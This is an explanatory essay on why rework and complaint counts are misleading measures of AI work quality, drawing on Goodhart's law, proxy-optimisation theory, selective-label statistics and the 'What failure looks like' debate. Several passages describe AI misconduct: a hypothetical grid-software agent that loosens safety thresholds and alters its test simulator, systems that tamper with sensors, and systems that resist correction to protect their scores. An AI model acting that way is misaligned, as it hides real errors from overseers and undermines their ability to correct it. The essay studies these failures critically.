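# When AI systems are judged by downstream outcomes that stand in for correct work

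## The goal, the measure and the feedback loop

Organisations that use AI systems to write software, answer customers or decide claims often judge those systems by what happens after they deliver their output. A software team measures how much of the AI-written code its programmers later had to change. A support department counts the customers who wrote back about the same problem, and a benefits office counts appeals. Managers have good reasons to like these figures. The records already exist and cost little to collect, and no expert has to determine the right answer for each item. The figures are also informative, since people usually redo wrong work more often than right work.

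Whether an output shipped without rework can serve as the example for all these outcomes. An output ships when it goes out to whoever uses it, and rework is any correction or repetition of delivered work, whether or not any system records it. Suppose a firm has an AI system read its supplier contracts and copy the main terms into a database. If the system enters an account number that does not exist, the first payment bounces and a clerk fixes the entry the same day. If it enters a cancellation deadline a year too late, the entry looks like any other until the firm misses the deadline. Even then, the staff may blame the supplier, or correct the date by hand and tell nobody. The absence of rework is therefore close to proof that the account number was right, but only weak evidence that the deadline was. A count of outputs with no recorded rework includes both correct work and wrong work for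 which nobody recorded a correction.

### Errors made and errors caught

The true objective is what the people deploying the system want, which here is correct work. A proxy is a measurable quantity that they use in its place. The proxies here come from downstream outcomes, which are events recorded after someone has used the output, such as a return, a complaint, an appeal or a revert (the undoing of a code change). The absence of these events is also an outcome, and it matters most because most such schemes count it as success.

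The error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people notice and record as wrong. An undetected error is a wrong output that goes into the record as a success. The detection rate is hard to work out in practice because an organisation would need to know the total number of wrong outputs, including the ones it didn't detect.

If *e* is the error rate and *d* is the detection rate, the share of items that come back for rework is *e* × *d*, the share that passes is 1 − *e* × *d*, and the share that is wrong but passes is *e* × (1 − *d*). These formulas assume for now that nobody sends back a correct item. Here are two invented systems, each handling 1,000 items.

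| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 100 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong items caught and reworked | 80 | 60 |
| Items that pass without rework | 920 | 940 |
| Wrong items among those that pass | 20 | 140 |

B has a higher pass rate than A (94% against 92%), but it makes twice as many errors, and seven times as many of its errors pass. About one in seven of B's passed items is wrong, compared with about one in 46 of A's.

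The result holds for many other numbers. B has a higher pass rate than A whenever its error rate times its detection rate is less than 8%, so with an error rate of 20%, any detection rate below 40% is enough. A system that got every item wrong would still have a 95% pass rate if people caught only one error in twenty. That case is extreme, but a high pass rate alone does not rule it out.

The same ambiguity affects a single system over time. Suppose A's rework falls from 80 items to 60. A may now make 75 errors, of which people still catch 80%, so undetected errors have fallen from 20 to 15. Or A may still make 100 errors, of which people now catch only 60%, so undetected errors have doubled to 40. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the record, such as a check of some of the passed items against the right answers.

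People do sometimes send back correct work because they misread it or changed their minds. These returns don't necessarily make the measure more reliable. If 5% of correct items also came back, A would have 125 returns and B 100, and the gap in B's favour would grow because A produces more correct items for people to send back. The figures don't show why B's errors might escape notice so much more often. B's users may be busier, or its mistakes may look more plausible. There is also the problem that statisticians call selective labels, in which people learn the true result only for cases that an earlier decision exposed to checking.

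### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists and social scientists described this kind of problem in the 1970s. Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, who said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably has the better claim to priority. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997),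 in *'Improving ratings'*, an article about the auditing of British universities. Her wording is a smoother version of a sentence that the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin (1996) had published a year earlier in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*.

Goodhart's evidence for his law was weaker than its fame suggests. In 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy and variables such as incomes and interest rates. The relationship broke down within a couple of years for the broad definition of money, which the Bank preferred as its indicator, but held for a narrower one. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that in most developed countries the central bank's preferred definition had almost always failed worst. The oil shock and the other upheavals of those years affected every definition of money, so they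 do not by themselves explain this pattern. But he attributed much of the British breakdown to a rule change that led banks to compete for deposits, and in *Goodhart's law*, his entry for *The Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (2015), he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. A 1985 comparison of several developed economies by an economist named Andersen gave somewhat firmer support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper of the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that in each country the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones.

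Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his anecdotes applies closely to rework figures. Some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers under pressure to raise it left some citizens' complaints unrecorded, or delayed recording them until they had solved the case. Outsiders could hardly check this because there was no independent record of the complaints. Leaving an unsolved burglary unrecorded raises the clearance rate, just as failing to notice an error raises the pass rate.

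### Watching, choosing and training

Both laws allow that a proxy may be useful at first. They concern what happens when people act on it, and an organisation can act on a rework figure in quite different ways.

An organization can track an outcome figure without tying anyone's pay or any decision about the system to it. The figure may still mislead, since the share of errors that get detected changes for ordinary reasons (customers tire of complaining, a careful checker retires), but nothing pushes it steadily in the flattering direction. Campbell observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right, because votes had always been worth stealing, while nobody had used census figures for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

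An organisation can also use the rework figure to choose between systems, such as two products or fifty versions of the same product. The comparison is fair only if people catch every candidate's errors at the same rate. If the rates differ, choosing the lowest figure favours systems whose errors go unnoticed as well as systems that make few errors. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a low figure because its errors go unnoticed. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry points out that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and so may be lenient about manipulation. Similarly, a manager who bought system B and has reported a 94% pass rate to the board has little reason to look for the 140.

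Training puts more pressure on the measure than either of these, because a procedure repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers in whatever direction raises the score. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) starts from a standard definition of machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance on some tasks, as judged by a performance measure, improves with experience. This definition includes the measure but not the purpose behind it. The paper concludes that deep learning is by definition a process in which a measure is the target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the objective used in training is at best a proxy for the true one.

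When a system is trained to reduce rework, the rework count drops by one whether an adjustment turns a caught error into correct work or into an unnoticed error. The score does not distinguish between these changes, so training will reinforce whichever kind it happens to find. This requires no intention to deceive anywhere in the system. A buyer can only pick from the candidates on offer, but training produces behaviour that no candidate showed before, including errors that no checker has yet learned to look for.

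Optimisation pressure is how strongly people train or select a system to raise the proxy. Researchers have made the idea precise in several ways. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, puts the pressure on a scale from 0 to 1 and tracks the true reward as the pressure on a proxy reward rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and analyses when maximising the sum does harm.

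A feedback loop exists when measured outcomes are used to retrain, select or reward the system that produced them. Paying a supplier for each item that does not come back creates one, and so does retraining on past results. Suppose system B's owner labels the 940 passed items as good examples and the 60 reworked items as bad examples for retraining. About 15% of the items labelled good are wrong, and those labelled bad contain only the kinds of error that people catch. If the next version learns to avoid half of these catchable errors and otherwise stays the same, it makes 170 errors instead of 200. Its pass rate rises from 94% to 97%, but its detection rate falls from 30% to about 18% because most of the remaining errors are ones that nobody notices. If the owner repeats this until no items are reworked, the pass rate reaches 100%, but 140 items in every thousand are still wrong and there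 are no new bad examples to train on.

This is a mild case because it assumes that retraining never turns a caught error into an unnoticed one, and that the system learns nothing from the wrong items among the "good" examples. If either assumption fails, more than 140 errors could remain at the end.

No single kind of evidence can settle how often real systems behave like this. Mathematical theory can identify the conditions under which pushing harder on a proxy harms the goal, but an insurer cannot learn from it whether its own claims meet those conditions. Statistics can show how much can be inferred about errors that nobody checked for. In experiments, researchers know the right answers and can track score and correctness separately, but the tasks are usually tidier than ordinary work. Studies of AI-written code follow real output over months, though many have to rely on the same recorded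 corrections whose meaning is in doubt. Reports from companies and users can show what organisations actually count and pay for, but most come from people with something to sell or a grievance. When a court or an auditor has reopened old automated decisions, public records can occasionally show both how many people objected and how many decisions were wrong.

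## Why optimising the measure can lose the goal

Recorded rework, *r* = *e* × *d*, depends on both the error rate *e* and the detection rate *d*, but only the error rate describes the quality of the work. Halving either rate halves *r*, but halving *e* also halves the share of work with undetected errors, *u* = *e* × (1 − *d*), while halving *d* increases it. Suppose a system starts with an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%. Here are three ways to cut its rework from 8% to 4%.

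| | Start | Half the errors | Half the detection | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate *e* | 10% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Detection rate *d* | 80% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Recorded rework *r* | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Undetected errors *u* | 2% | 1% | 6% | 4% |

Every error is either caught or missed, so *r* + *u* = *e*. When rework falls by four points, undetected errors fall only if the error rate falls by more than four points. In the last column, the system has improved from ten errors per hundred items to eight, but twice as many errors now go undetected. A firm that loses far more from a missed deadline than from a bounced payment might have been better off before.

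A manager or training procedure that works from *r* alone will tend to take the easiest of these routes, which may change over time. Early on, there may be plenty of plain mistakes that are easy to fix. Once those are gone, each further correct item takes more effort, while a vaguer answer or a more confident tone may still reduce complaints. Rework can therefore be a good guide at first and a bad one later. The danger comes entirely from differences in the detection rate *d*, whether between systems or over time. If *d* could not vary, rework would fall only when errors fell, and optimising for it would do no harm.

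### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant, and it is unavoidable unless the proxy is exact. Choosing the highest scores also means choosing whatever separates the proxy from the goal. In the simplest model, the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus normally distributed noise. When the measure is the pass rate, 1 − *r*, and the goal is the share of correct work, 1 − *e*, the difference is *u*, the share of undetected errors. Choosing the system with the highest pass rate therefore means choosing the one with the highest sum of correct work and undetected errors.

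Suppose a firm compares fifty versions of its contract-reading system and expresses *G* and *u* as deviations from the average version, so that both have a mean of zero. Suppose also that they are independent and normal, with equal variance. The expected *G* of a version that scores *M* is then *M*/2, because *G* and *u* contribute equally to the variation in *M*. A version whose pass rate is four points above average will on average do two points more correct work and have two points more undetected errors. For independent normal variables in general, the expected *G* is *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*u*)), so if the variance of undetected errors is three times that of correctness, on average only one of the four points comes from more correct work.

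In this model the firm should still choose the top scorer, since a higher *M* always means a higher expected *G*, but the work will tend to be worse than the score led it to expect. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a version that makes more errors also has more errors for people to miss. If undetected errors vary a lot between versions and are highest where the work is worst, a high pass rate can predict bad work, as it did with systems A and B. In the normal model this happens when the covariance of *G* and *u* is below −Var(*G*).

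Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which people learned to trust it. A firm whose clerks had rework rates between 5% and 15% may have learned that fewer corrections meant better work. An AI system with a rework rate of 0.5% is outside that range, and the old pattern may have been a simplification that worked only within it. The relationship between proxy and goal can also change abruptly, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Similarly, if the one clerk who logs corrections can process at most 50 a day, a system that delivers 5,000 items a day will show a pass rate of at least 99%, however bad the work is.

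Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure without improving the goal. An error reaches the rework record only if somebody notices it, reports it and has the report entered. If the firm replaces its one-click error button with a two-page form, reports will drop and the contracts will be no more accurate. A manager can also lower the rework figure directly by relabelling corrections as "updates".

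Some interventions improve the work but weaken the measure. Suppose the firm makes all its suppliers use one standard contract. The system makes fewer errors, and people spot the remaining ones more easily. But much of the earlier link between low rework and good work may have come from some contracts being tidier than others. Without that difference, the remaining variation in rework is a weaker sign of quality, and selecting further for low rework achieves less.

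Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. If the firm pays its vendor for each item that does not come back, it gives the vendor a reason to care about the figure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their model, the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as fixed. A vendor could do this if it also runs the screen where customers report errors. Even without such payments, a vendor that knows buyers will compare rework over a one-month trial can enter the version whose errors take longest to surface.

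### Conditions for harm

The four variants describe how a proxy can fail, but not how far a firm can safely optimise one. Several theorists have tried to find the conditions under which optimising a proxy further makes things worse.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* summarises results by El-Mhamdi with Hoang (2024) and with Majka (2025) on how the correlation between proxy and goal changes among the models with the highest proxy scores as selection becomes stricter. The change depends on whether the goal, or the gap between proxy and goal, has the heavier tail, meaning that it produces very large values more often. If the goal has the heavier tail, the best scores come mainly from real quality and optimisation keeps helping. As the gap's tail becomes heavier in comparison, the correlation falls towards zero and optimisation becomes useless. If the gap's tail is heavier still, the correlation turns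 negative and stricter selection lowers the expected value of the goal, in some cases without limit. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors proved this only for particular families of distributions.

These results don't carry over directly to a pass rate, which can't exceed 100%, but something roughly similar can happen. A system can reach 99.9% by making almost no errors or by making errors that almost nobody catches. If systems with unnoticeable errors are much easier to find than nearly flawless ones, they will make up most of the top scorers. Heavy tails apply more directly if the firm counts money instead of items, since one missed cancellation deadline can cost more than a thousand bounced payments.

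*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out. It also argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The argument for caution is reasonable, but the same ignorance weakens the claim about the default, because nobody can know that the tails are the harmful kind without measuring them.

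Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled what happens to the features that a proxy omits. Neth restates and criticises their model in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy article. The model represents the world as a list of features, such as the accuracy of account numbers and of deadlines, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources. Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum.

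The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while an omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature a little would free some of the budget without affecting the proxy, and using the freed budget to increase an included feature would raise the proxy. So the proxy was not at its maximum.

In the contract example, wrong account numbers lead to rework, but wrong deadlines mostly don't. A system with limited capacity and enough training on rework would therefore eventually put no effort into getting deadlines right. The weak point in applying the theorem here is the assumption that the two fields compete for capacity. If learning to read contracts well improves both, neglecting deadlines frees no capacity, and the theorem does not apply. It fits better where tasks do compete, for instance for the time a system spends checking its output.

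Even when the theorem applies, optimising the proxy can leave true utility higher than it was at the start. Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, and a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Maximising the proxy gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, so true utility is about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started with both features at 3, with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with both at 2, with a utility of 4.

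Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition for eventual harm, which they call compactness. It roughly requires that no one can trade one feature for another forever while staying within the budget and keeping utility above a fixed level. Neth objects that this guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. He also points out that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound. The second objection matters here because the share of correct work cannot fall below zero.

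He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any feasible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, proxy optimisation must end in a worse state than it started from. A firm could plausibly meet the condition if most of its deadlines are now right and a database full of wrong ones would be worse than what it has, however good the account numbers were. But the result covers only the end of the process, not how soon the decline begins, and the basic model leaves out uncertainty and other people's reactions.

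In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider objectives that, like a rework count, score outcomes and ignore how the system produced them. A system with no information about its surroundings or its designer's wishes does little good, but it also lacks the competence to do much harm. A highly capable system pursuing an arbitrary objective can do far worse. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic.

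Their main theorem is that a proxy must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the true objective if a fully capable system is to stay above the threshold. Here *p* is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that such a system could bring about any one specified outcome, and *D* is a statistical distance that roughly follows the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome. The designer also has to describe alternatives, since most outcomes on any list will turn out to be unattainable. If no single outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achieved, the designer needs about a million descriptions.

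This theorem makes the strong assumption that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Learning that one wrong deadline is bad would then teach the system nothing about other wrong deadlines. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the system can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. They argue that the system would probably still need an impractical amount of information, but real systems may generalise in ways that neither version covers.

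One illustration is an imaginary coding agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Recorded outages become rarer while the risk of a serious blackout grows. This failure takes a competent agent, because an incompetent one would be unlikely to get its changes accepted.

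A more hopeful theorem in the same paper, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited capability. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy of that size, combined with some level of pressure, does better than the uninformed baseline. In the model, a penalty for straying from baseline behaviour limits the pressure. The theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and courses of action, including several uninformed courses of action that look equally good beforehand but have some chance of not being so. It establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, so a firm can't use it to tell whether its own rework count is one or how hard to optimise it.

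### "Get what we can measure"

In Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano extends the worry from single organisations to society. He argues that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, sets out the argument that easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than others and that machine learning widens the difference. On this argument, people will therefore give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they care about in policing, law-making and business, and will hand over more and more of the decisions. Eventually, pursuing the stand-ins will no longer serve the real goals, and by then people will be unable to take back control.

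The last step needs the most support, because people normally abandon a measure once they see that it has failed. Clarke offers five reasons why they might not. Competitors who kept using the measure would overtake anyone who stopped, and those who profit from it would lobby against change. People could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong, since every available figure would be improving. They might have come to depend on the systems and lost the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems might resist correction because it would lower their scores. Christiano likewise said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world (mostly AI systems by then) would not want them to.

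In one of Clarke's examples, an AI police service must minimise the number of complaints by the end of the day, as a stand-in for public safety. Even without any long-term plan, it might offer better protection to people who don't file complaints. Clarke also describes CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and which affects officers' promotion. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at around 40%. These figures are weak evidence because Clarke took them from a podcast, and he acknowledges that the system at first made cities much safer.

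A post called *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections and presents none of them as decisive. The first is that people generally try a new method on everything, notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there without much harm. The post's example is George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet.

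One reply was that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could ignore, whereas an autonomous system may act before anyone notices a mistake, and its mistakes may be subtler. This seems right. Nobody could overlook 500 gallons of vinegar, so the example is reassuring about failures that obvious, but not very reassuring about a wrong deadline in a database, where the measure looks good because nobody has noticed the error.

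Another objection in the critique was that the predicted trend showed no particular sign of appearing by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. Defenders pointed to biased classifiers, and to Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms made users' opinions more extreme because extreme users click more predictably. Russell's claim is disputed, so it is weak evidence. Another reply was that the argument only applies once AI runs most of the economy. If so, the lack of an early trend doesn't count against the argument, but the argument is also harder to test in advance.

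The remaining objection was that ease of measurement is only one of many things, including the availability of large datasets, that might determine where AI advances fastest. A defender answered that deep learning would probably overcome the other limitations in time, and that the difficulty of getting AI to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the most likely to remain. The essay's argument depends heavily on this forecast.

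Carl Shulman raised a different doubt in the comments on the essay, where he said he thought the halfway situation was unstable. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and that people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly all control. He also quoted an earlier text in which Christiano observed that a system judged through sensors can either make the world good or control what the sensors receive, and that controlling the sensors is much easier. The system faces the same choice between lowering *e* and lowering *d*.

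Christiano replied that he expected people to avoid the most overt failures, such as tampering with sensors, for a long time. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps that hint at what is happening, and a weaker AI could recognise the hints and assign a low reward. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but late. His median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His reply depends on someone checking the steps as well as the result, and an organisation that records only whether work came back does not check the steps.

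### When a proxy is still worth using

The alternative to an imperfect measure may be worse. Rohin Shah made this point against one of Clarke's examples, biased algorithms in policing. He was not sure that people, on reflection, would choose biased humans over a biased algorithm if the algorithm led to less crime at lower cost. Clarke conceded that an algorithm with an easily measured goal might sometimes be the better choice, but said the decision should also take into account whether the algorithm would become entrenched or set a precedent. He sees the pressure on academics to publish as a case where an easily measured goal does some harm but may well be worth keeping.

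Neth states the trade-off in terms of the ideal proxy loss, which is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state that maximises the proxy. In his example with *x* and *y*, it is about 2.4. If discovering and pursuing the true goal would lose more utility than that, the proxy is the better choice. For the contract firm, having a lawyer read every contract again might easily cost more than the missed deadlines do. Neth also compares using the proxy with leaving things as they are, and by that standard the person who started with both features at 2 was right to use it.

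A proxy may also be fine for small improvements and harmful only when pushed to the limit. Neth therefore considers a modest strategy: improve the proxy as long as the true goal improves too, stop when it gets worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the true goal is rising or falling, not measuring it exactly. But he admits that even this can be hard to know, since the harm may be delayed or have some other cause. A rework figure isn't enough to tell a firm when to stop, because the firm also needs some idea of how many errors people notice, report and record.

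## How wrong results go uncounted

A firm must estimate its detection rate mainly from the errors it already knows about, which are rarely a fair sample of all its errors. This bias can arise without any cheating if people check only the items that look odd.

### Learning only from the cases people checked

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if a judge releases them beforehand. Researchers testing a program that predicts who will fail to appear can therefore check its predictions only for released defendants, and judges don't release people at random.

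In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. If an AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the system would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no record because no loan was made. Suppose the cases without a record make up 10% of all applications and both kinds of mistake count equally. These cases could then make the AI system's error rate ten percentage points lower than the officers', if all these applicants would have repaid, or ten points higher, if none would have. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow this range.

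Analysts could try to fill the gap by looking at similar applicants who did get loans, but officers may have noticed something in the interview that never reached the file. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results. A single answer requires further assumptions, including that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people always decide some easy cases the same way. If no clerk at the contract firm ever opens a contract whose entry looks normal, reweighting cannot show how often normal-looking entries are wrong.

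Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution called contraction. It starts with the most lenient judge, who has released the most people and so has the fullest record of outcomes. The program chooses which of those people to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers then compare the share of the remaining people who failed to appear with the share among those the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases. The contract firm could compare its clerks in a similar way. If contracts are assigned at random, and the most careful clerk finds errors in 9% of them while the others find errors in 4%, the others are probably missing more than half of the contracts that contain errors.

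A randomised trial can also help with some comparisons. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which only some officers get AI advice. Random assignment gives both groups roughly the same share of applicants who would repay, so researchers can work out which group refuses more good borrowers by counting the good borrowers each group approves. A firm can't do this with rework figures, because two AI systems given the same contracts produce different entries, and the firm doesn't know how many of each system's entries are wrong.

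### Verification bias

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. Patients with a normal test result seldom get a definitive check such as a biopsy, so doctors mostly find out whether the test was right when its result was abnormal. Begg and Greenes warned in *Biometrics* in 1983 that leaving out the unchecked patients can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy. They added that any correction needs assumptions about how doctors choose whom to check.

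In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an example of 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Disease found by biopsy | 50 | 5 |
| Disease expected among all patients | 67 | 50 |

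Biopsies found 55 patients with the disease, and 50 of them had an abnormal scan, which suggests that the scan's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it picks up) is 91%. The last row shows the results after Begg and Greenes's correction, which assumes that unchecked patients are like the checked patients with the same scan result. Five of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found disease, so about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans should have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the scan clears, rises from 58% to 91%.

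The same arithmetic applies to rework if errors take the place of the disease and complaints take the place of abnormal scans. Sensitivity is then the detection rate, the share of errors that draw a complaint. A firm that investigates most complaints, but only a tenth of the items nobody complained about, would estimate its detection rate at 91% when the better estimate is 57%.

The correction is fragile, however, because it depends on the few missed cases of disease that happen to be found. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. One case would make it 87% and none would make it 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive check. They measured the test's accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected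 estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. They estimated that the study was about as precise as one with 100 fully checked patients.

Published research can have the same weakness. One study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case among the patients checked would have cut that to 70%. Similarly, if a firm checks forty uncontested items and finds nothing wrong, a single error among them could have changed its estimate substantially.

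The correction also goes wrong if doctors use information other than the scan to decide which patients to check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that the share of patients with a given result who turn out to be ill is then biased. The same problem will often arise in an office, where clerks tend to open a file because something else about it seemed wrong.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and a later review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. The problem also occurs in medical AI. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Corbin and colleagues (2023), who showed that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort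 estimates of its performance on other patients.

### When nobody complains

Nobody deliberately checks most outputs, and the organisation relies on the people who use them to report errors. A user has to notice the error, know where to report it, decide it is worth reporting, and reach somebody who will record it. If only 60% of the remaining errors get through each of these four steps, about 13% of all errors are recorded.

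Machine learning researchers study a similar problem, called positive and unlabelled learning, in which some true cases are labelled and no other cases are. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of people with a disease, who may see a doctor depending on their finances and how severe their symptoms are. A missing diagnosis therefore doesn't show that someone is healthy. Some true cases can be more likely to be labelled than others, just as users can be more likely to report some errors than others.

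A support system might give wrong answers 10% of the time to both business and private customers. If businesses report 60% of the errors and private customers report 10%, the complaint record will show error rates of 6% and 1%. A manager who trusted that record would put more staff on business accounts, even though nine errors go unreported for every one that private customers report.

People also leave errors unreported because they have already fixed them. A bookkeeper who can correct a wrong date in two seconds has little reason to report it, so the figures may make a system look best where its users are most competent.

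Some wrong answers go uncounted because the people who receive them don't yet know that anything is wrong. Bajaj (2026) recounts in *Evaluation Blindness* how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal later held it liable. A customer who gets an answer like this has no reason to complain until he asks for the money.

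A wrong result can also go uncounted even when someone complains about it. The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, in use from 1999, produced discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Bajaj attributes the long delay in exposing this to checks that treated the system's own output as the truth. Under such checks, a branch manager who disputes the accounts appears to have money missing.

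Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented failures and counted 53% as silent, meaning they came to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. This is a rough figure from one independent researcher's small sample. The sample can't include failures that nobody discovered, so it may understate how common silent failures are.

### When errors surface late

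Even errors that people will eventually report can fall outside the period in which a firm counts them. Suppose each hidden error has the same chance of surfacing every day, and half have surfaced after 90 days. The share still hidden halves every 90 days, so the share that has surfaced after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/90). A firm that counts errors for only 30 days would count about 21% of them.

| Days since delivery | Errors that have surfaced |
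|---|---|
| 30 | 21% |
| 90 | 50% |
| 180 | 75% |
| 365 | 94% |

These percentages cover only errors that eventually surface. If half of all errors never surface, the 30-day window catches about 10% of the total.

Delay can also distort comparisons. If one system makes 100 errors with a median delay of 90 days, about 21 will surface in the first month. If another makes 200 errors with a median delay of 180 days, about 22 will. A one-month trial would show almost no difference between them.

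A firm can correct for delay if it knows how long errors in older work took to surface. Twenty reports in the first 30 days would then suggest about 97 eventually. But a new version of the system may make different mistakes, with different delays. The estimate also assumes, for simplicity, that errors surface at a constant rate. A wrong cancellation deadline may be very unlikely to surface for eleven months, then very likely to surface in the week when the firm tries to cancel.

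### When the record becomes training data

The owner of system B retrained it as if every output that nobody sent back were correct, which left its unnoticed errors in place. The same assumption can also teach a system new errors. Suppose customers ask whether a ticket is refundable, and the right answer is no. Of those who get this answer, 8% complain at once. Only 3% of those who get the wrong answer complain within 30 days, because most find out later, when they claim the money. If answers without complaints are labelled correct, training favours the wrong answer, and collecting more of these labels strengthens the effect.

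The system's decisions can also affect where people look for errors next, which researchers have studied in detail for predictive policing. Police forces use software that forecasts crime from past records, send officers where the forecast is highest, and feed the crimes those officers find back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) builds on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied the algorithm of PredPol, a widely used product, to drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use from public health data, which didn't depend on where the police had been. In their simulation, the software repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved well away from the estimated crime rates.

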